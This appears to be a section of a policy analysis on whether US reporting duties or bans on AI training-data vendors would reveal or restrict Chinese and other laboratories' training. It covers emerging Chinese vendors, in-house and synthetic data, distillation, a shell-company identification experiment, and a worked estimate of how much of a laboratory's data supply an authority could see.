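Appen, an Australian company, is one of the oldest data-labelling companies, and The Information reports that it increasingly serves Chinese model builders. Vendors' customers sometimes cut their spending, which gives vendors a reason to look for work in new countries. Hausenloy and colleagues list Appen beside Scale and Surge as a typical specialised vendor, but a US rule would probably not cover its sales from Australia to China unless an American subsidiary made them. As a close US ally, Australia might agree to pass a matching law.

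China has no obvious reason to pass such a law, so much depends on how well Chinese vendors can replace American ones. Dagher thinks they cannot yet. He cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who toured most of China's main laboratories in spring 2026 and reported "almost no data industry" comparable to the American one. Lambert's own account, Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, is more cautious. The laboratories told him that Chinese vendors existed but did relatively poor work, so it was often better to build environments in-house. Xu (2026) heard much the same on his own visit, described in *Why Do (Some) Chinese AI Labs Distill?* One team had tried Chinese vendors and decided they were a waste of time.

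Investors are now betting that this will change. UniPat, founded in late 2025 by former employees of Alibaba, Moonshot and Tencent, makes realistic tests and training data for AI models. According to Huxiu's *前员工开的AI评测公司，阿里领投25亿美元估值* (2026), Alibaba was in talks in September 2026 to lead a $300 million investment in UniPat at a valuation of $2.5 billion. Tencent and the venture firm HongShan, formerly Sequoia China, might join, but the parties had not settled the terms.

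UniPat's published work resembles what American vendors sell. One of its tests has a model complete 106 tasks in 23 business programs, and another contains 3,213 cases from medicine, finance and law, with about 22 grading points each. American laboratories have begun citing its tests in reports on their own models. Humanlaya, another new Chinese company, looks for the internal records of bankrupt businesses that had about 100 employees at their peak. 虎嗅网 says such suppliers rebuild a bankrupt company's ticketing and messaging systems around its records so that a model can work inside them.

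Actual orders are much smaller than these valuations. The Information's *Why China’s Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation* puts the orders behind one such valuation at $30 million, which is 1.5% of Mercor's annualized revenue in June. Huxiu reports that a few of the new Chinese companies have passed $100 million in revenue, but three companies of that size would together take in at least as much as the highest estimate of China's whole budget for high-end training data. Revenue from exports or simpler labelling work might explain the difference. Some of the revenue may also not come from data, since Huxiu reports that vendors have counted betting turnover as income.

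Quality also varies a lot. 虎嗅 describes a 5-million-yuan order (about $700,000) that passed through so many subcontractors that the price per item fell to between 1.5 and 3 yuan. The suppliers labelled the first 5% carefully and padded the rest. A laboratory that trains on such material wastes computing time as well as money.

Xu expects good Chinese vendors to appear anyway. He calls the data trade a low-margin business that is easy to enter and far easier to build than an advanced chip-making equipment industry. He is probably right about entry, but the people Barber and Denain interviewed found it hard to maintain quality while growing, and a new vendor cannot solve that problem just by raising money. Chinese vendors can probably replace some American products already, especially in Chinese-language work, and could replace many more within a few years. Lambert's observation, though reasonable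 in spring 2026, is therefore a poor basis for a law that might take effect in 2028.

### What laboratories make for themselves

No laboratory appears to have published what share of its environments it builds itself. One founder told Barber and Denain that there had been "substantially more in-housing" recently. Building in-house lets laboratories avoid paying a vendor's margin and keep their training priorities confidential. In some fields, such as AI research, they also have better experts than any vendor. Authorities worried about AI that improves AI would most like to see orders for AI research tasks, but laboratories may buy these least.

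DeepSeek comes closest to having published an inventory. Its technical report on V3.2, a model released in December 2025, lists about 85,000 tasks for training the model as an agent. DeepSeek extracted some from existing material, such as code on GitHub, and generated the others with AI. About 50,000 were search tasks, and only 4,417 were general tasks in wholly artificial environments. If the list is complete, vendors would have had no record of this part of the model's training.

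DeepSeek has since started buying data. 虎嗅网 reports that the company now has staff dedicated to purchasing it, even though nine in ten of its researchers reportedly work on data themselves. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba also bought more from outside vendors in 2026. But Moonshot seldom buys, according to one vendor. That is hard to reconcile with some analysts' belief that environments from Surge did much to improve Moonshot's models, unless a few purchases made a large difference.

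Large Chinese companies can also hire specialists without a vendor. Novaknown's *China’s Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026) describes two recruitment platforms, Alibaba's Siriser and ByteDance's Xpert, that pay professionals 100 to 500 yuan per task, or roughly $15 to $75. American vendors typically charge $200 to $2,000 per task. The actual saving is smaller than these figures suggest, because the vendor's price also covers checking, software and failed drafts. Still, a company with its own platform can get expert work without a sale that anyone could report. The Chinese government supports the practice, and in June 2026 its National Data Administration called for experts to take a larger part in preparing data for reinforcement learning.

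AI-generated tasks are cheaper still, but many are useless. *Rufus-Air* kept only about a fifth of its 10,000 synthetic tasks. Undetected useless tasks are expensive, because a laboratory spends about $2,400 on computing for each task it trains on, according to an estimate Barber and Denain cite. Suppose a laboratory saves $500 by generating a task instead of buying one. If generated tasks are useless 21 percentage points more often than bought ones, the wasted computing cancels the saving. As AI models get better at writing and checking tasks, fewer will be useless, and laboratories will have less reason to buy them.

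Laboratories also mix purchased data with data they generate. A laboratory that buys 100,000 items may rework them into 300,000, according to 虎嗅网. The vendor would accurately report the sale of 100,000 items, but that covers only a third of what the model trains on.

Free collections also replace some purchases. Prime Intellect, an AI company, runs a public hub of environments and pays people to add to it. The examples Barber and Denain give are based on well-known tests, textbook questions and AI research exercises. These may help a laboratory that is short of mathematics or coding tasks, but they contain much less of the private paperwork that insurers and law firms handle. Competitors can also download them, so a laboratory that wants an advantage needs other material.

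Some suppliers of training data are companies whose main business is something else. OpenAI works with the shopping companies Shopify and Stripe, and Anthropic with Benchling, which makes software for biologists. Barber and Denain think such partners often help create environments or tasks. 虎嗅网 reports that the founder of a profitable Chinese app company asked an acquaintance at DeepSeek for technical advice and was told to sell his users' data instead. A duty written for data vendors might not cover a shopping site or an app developer that supplies training data on the side.

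A laboratory can also train its model on the answers of a competitor's model, which is called distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its models. Xu explains distillation as a way to make up for a shortage of data. The three companies are independent, whereas the laboratories inside Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance can use data from their parents' other businesses. Distillation would leave traces in Anthropic's logs, but a data vendor would have no record of it in its customer files.

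All these alternatives have limits. An in-house team can hardly include an expert in every profession, and a founder told Barber and Denain that the big vendors' main advantage was that "they have the guys" when a laboratory needs to grow quickly. Mercor estimates that leading laboratories have so far obtained only 2% to 5% of the data they will need. The company would benefit if customers believed this, but Chinese laboratories' growing purchases are some evidence that demand for outside work remains strong. Vendors' reports would therefore probably show more about training in law, finance and medicine than in coding or AI research.

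### Buyers behind other companies

The best evidence on whether sellers ask who their customers are comes from company-formation agents, who set up companies for clients. Under international standards, these agents should collect proof of a client's identity. In *Global Shell Games* (2012), the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested whether they do by posing as consultants who wanted to form a company confidentially. They sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 agents in 182 countries.

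Some emails came from an apparently low-risk customer, while others contained signs of corruption or of links to terrorism. Others mentioned the international rules or offered extra money for confidentiality. The researchers assigned the emails to agents at random, so they could measure how each detail changed the replies.

Of the replies, 48% did not ask for proper identification, and 22% did not ask for any identity documents. Agents in the United States, Britain and other rich countries did worse than those in tax havens. Reminding agents of the rules did not make them more careful, even when the email mentioned penalties, but offering them more money made them less careful. Agents were less likely to answer a customer who looked corrupt, but when they did answer, they asked for certified documents less often than they did with low-risk customers.

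The experiment measured what agents asked for by email. Some might have asked for a passport later, before completing the sale, and others might have accepted a forged one, so the results do not show exactly how many buyers could have stayed anonymous. But the experiment does show that a written standard accomplishes little where nobody enforces it. US federal law did not then require formation agents to identify the owners of the companies they set up, which probably helps explain why American agents did badly.

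Data vendors should do better than this if the law requires it, because a vendor may spend weeks discussing a million-dollar order with the customer's engineers, while a formation agent sells a cheap, standard product to a stranger. But a small vendor with only two customers has far more to lose by turning one away. The experiment's result on extra money suggests that an authority would have to inspect such vendors.

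Chinese orders may pass through several subcontractors in the normal course of business, as the 5-million-yuan order did, so an intermediary is not necessarily hiding anything. An American vendor near the end of such a chain might honestly record the company that pays it without knowing which laboratory will train on the data. The duty would have to require the vendor to ask who the final user is, and some contractors would refuse to say because their own contracts forbid it.

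### How much of a buyer's supply an authority would see

A simple formula puts these gaps together:

Visible share = share bought outside × share from covered vendors × share attributed to the true buyer × share above the reporting threshold.

The table covers two invented cases, an ordinary laboratory that buys most of its training material openly and a laboratory that wants to avoid notice and produces most of its own. The shares are by value, and each applies to what remains after the previous ones.

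| Share | Ordinary laboratory | Laboratory that wants to stay unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Bought outside | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| From covered vendors | 0.75 | 0.3 |
| Attributed to the true buyer | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Above the reporting threshold | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Visible to the authority | about 36% | 1.5% |

None of the inputs is a measurement. The 0.75 matches the market share that Dagher attributes to four American companies, a figure with no known origin. The 0.5 for attribution is close to the proportion of formation agents' replies that asked for proper identification, but data vendors could be much better or worse. The result depends heavily on the share of material bought outside, which is especially uncertain. If the ordinary laboratory bought 40% of its material instead of 60%, the authority would see 24% of the total, and if it bought 80%, the authority would see 49%.

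Suppose each laboratory uses training material worth $100 million a year. The authority would see about $36 million of the ordinary laboratory's supply and $1.5 million of the supply of the laboratory that wants to stay unseen. In a market of nine ordinary laboratories and one that wants to stay unseen, the authority would see about $330 million out of $1 billion. It could truthfully tell Congress that it covered a third of the market while missing 98.5% of what the tenth laboratory used.

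Average coverage is misleading for detection because the most visible laboratories make up most of the average. The authority already knows of OpenAI and Anthropic and could learn something about their plans from their job advertisements, so it has more to gain from learning about a developer it does not know. If that developer is trying to avoid attention, its efforts lower several of the shares at once, and their product is close to zero.

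Better rules could raise the visible share of the secretive laboratory's supply to 20% at most, because the laboratory makes the other 80% itself. Extending the duty to every foreign vendor would raise the visible share from 1.5% to 5%. Perfect identification would then raise it to 10%, and abolishing the threshold would raise it to 20%. To see the data the laboratory makes, the authority would need information from the laboratory, its staff or its cloud provider.

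The estimate is too pessimistic in one way, since the authority can learn that a laboratory exists without seeing most of its purchases. A single report with the right name on it could lead an official to ask questions. But $1.5 million of customer-support tasks would look like an order from any mid-sized software firm, so the official would have no particular reason to ask.

Some unknown developers are not trying to hide. A new start-up with no data team may have to buy nearly all its training data and may not object to giving its name. If the threshold were low enough to catch its orders, the authority could see more of its supply than of OpenAI's. Reporting is therefore most likely to detect companies that are obscure but not hiding.

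For the restriction aim, the more useful measure is the share of a banned laboratory's supply that vendors would refuse to sell. The reporting threshold doesn't affect this share, because a ban applies to orders of any size. Given the secretive laboratory's other three figures, covered vendors would recognise and refuse 3% of the data it uses. An ordinary Chinese laboratory that buys openly from American vendors would lose a much larger share, at least until it found replacements.

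### Higher costs for a rival, and buyers out of sight

Dagher argues that a ban would be worthwhile even if Chinese laboratories could replace everything they lost, because doing so would use scarce labour and computing power. This argument supports the restriction aim, and it holds even if the authority does not know where the laboratories would get replacements.

How much a ban would cost Chinese laboratories depends on the quality of the replacements. The six largest reportedly spend an average of about $83 million a year each with American vendors. If one of them switched to Chinese material at half the price but could use only a third of it, it would have to buy three times as much to get the same amount of usable material. That would cost about $125 million a year, some $42 million more than before. Moonshot, valued at $50 billion according to 虎嗅网, could afford that, though the months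 it spent finding and testing new suppliers might hurt it more.

The delay might also be short. Xu predicts that if American companies stopped distillation, the laboratories that rely on it would suffer a temporary setback. He expects independent laboratories to suffer more than those inside large technology companies. A ban on vendors' sales might affect the two groups differently, since Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are the ones buying more from outside. But they also have the money to build replacements, and Alibaba may soon own part of UniPat.

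UniPat attracted this interest while American vendors were still free to sell to China, so Chinese vendors can grow without a ban. A ban would give them customers who currently prefer American products, and the vendors would improve by working on those customers' complaints about what their models still get wrong. The higher costs that Dagher wants to impose would therefore partly fund Chinese vendors' improvement.

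Displacement is also a concern for detection. If Alibaba moved its orders from Mercor to UniPat, supporters of restriction could count that as a success because Alibaba had lost a supplier it preferred, but an authority that wanted to know what Alibaba was training would lose a potential source of information. No US authority routinely receives such information now, but a reporting duty without a ban could provide it. Journalists and whistleblowers would also lose a source, since much of what they have learned about Chinese laboratories' purchases has come from the American side of the trade.

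A reporting duty by itself would give buyers some reason to leave, though less. American laboratories are unlikely to send their plans to a Chinese vendor just to avoid the reporting. They could more easily do a little more of the work themselves, since confidentiality is already one of their reasons for building in-house. If the ordinary laboratory cut its outside purchases from 60% of its supply to 50% in response, the authority would see about 30% of the total instead of 36%. The laboratory that wanted to stay unseen might stop buying from American vendors altogether, but the authority would lose sight of only the 1.5% it could see before.
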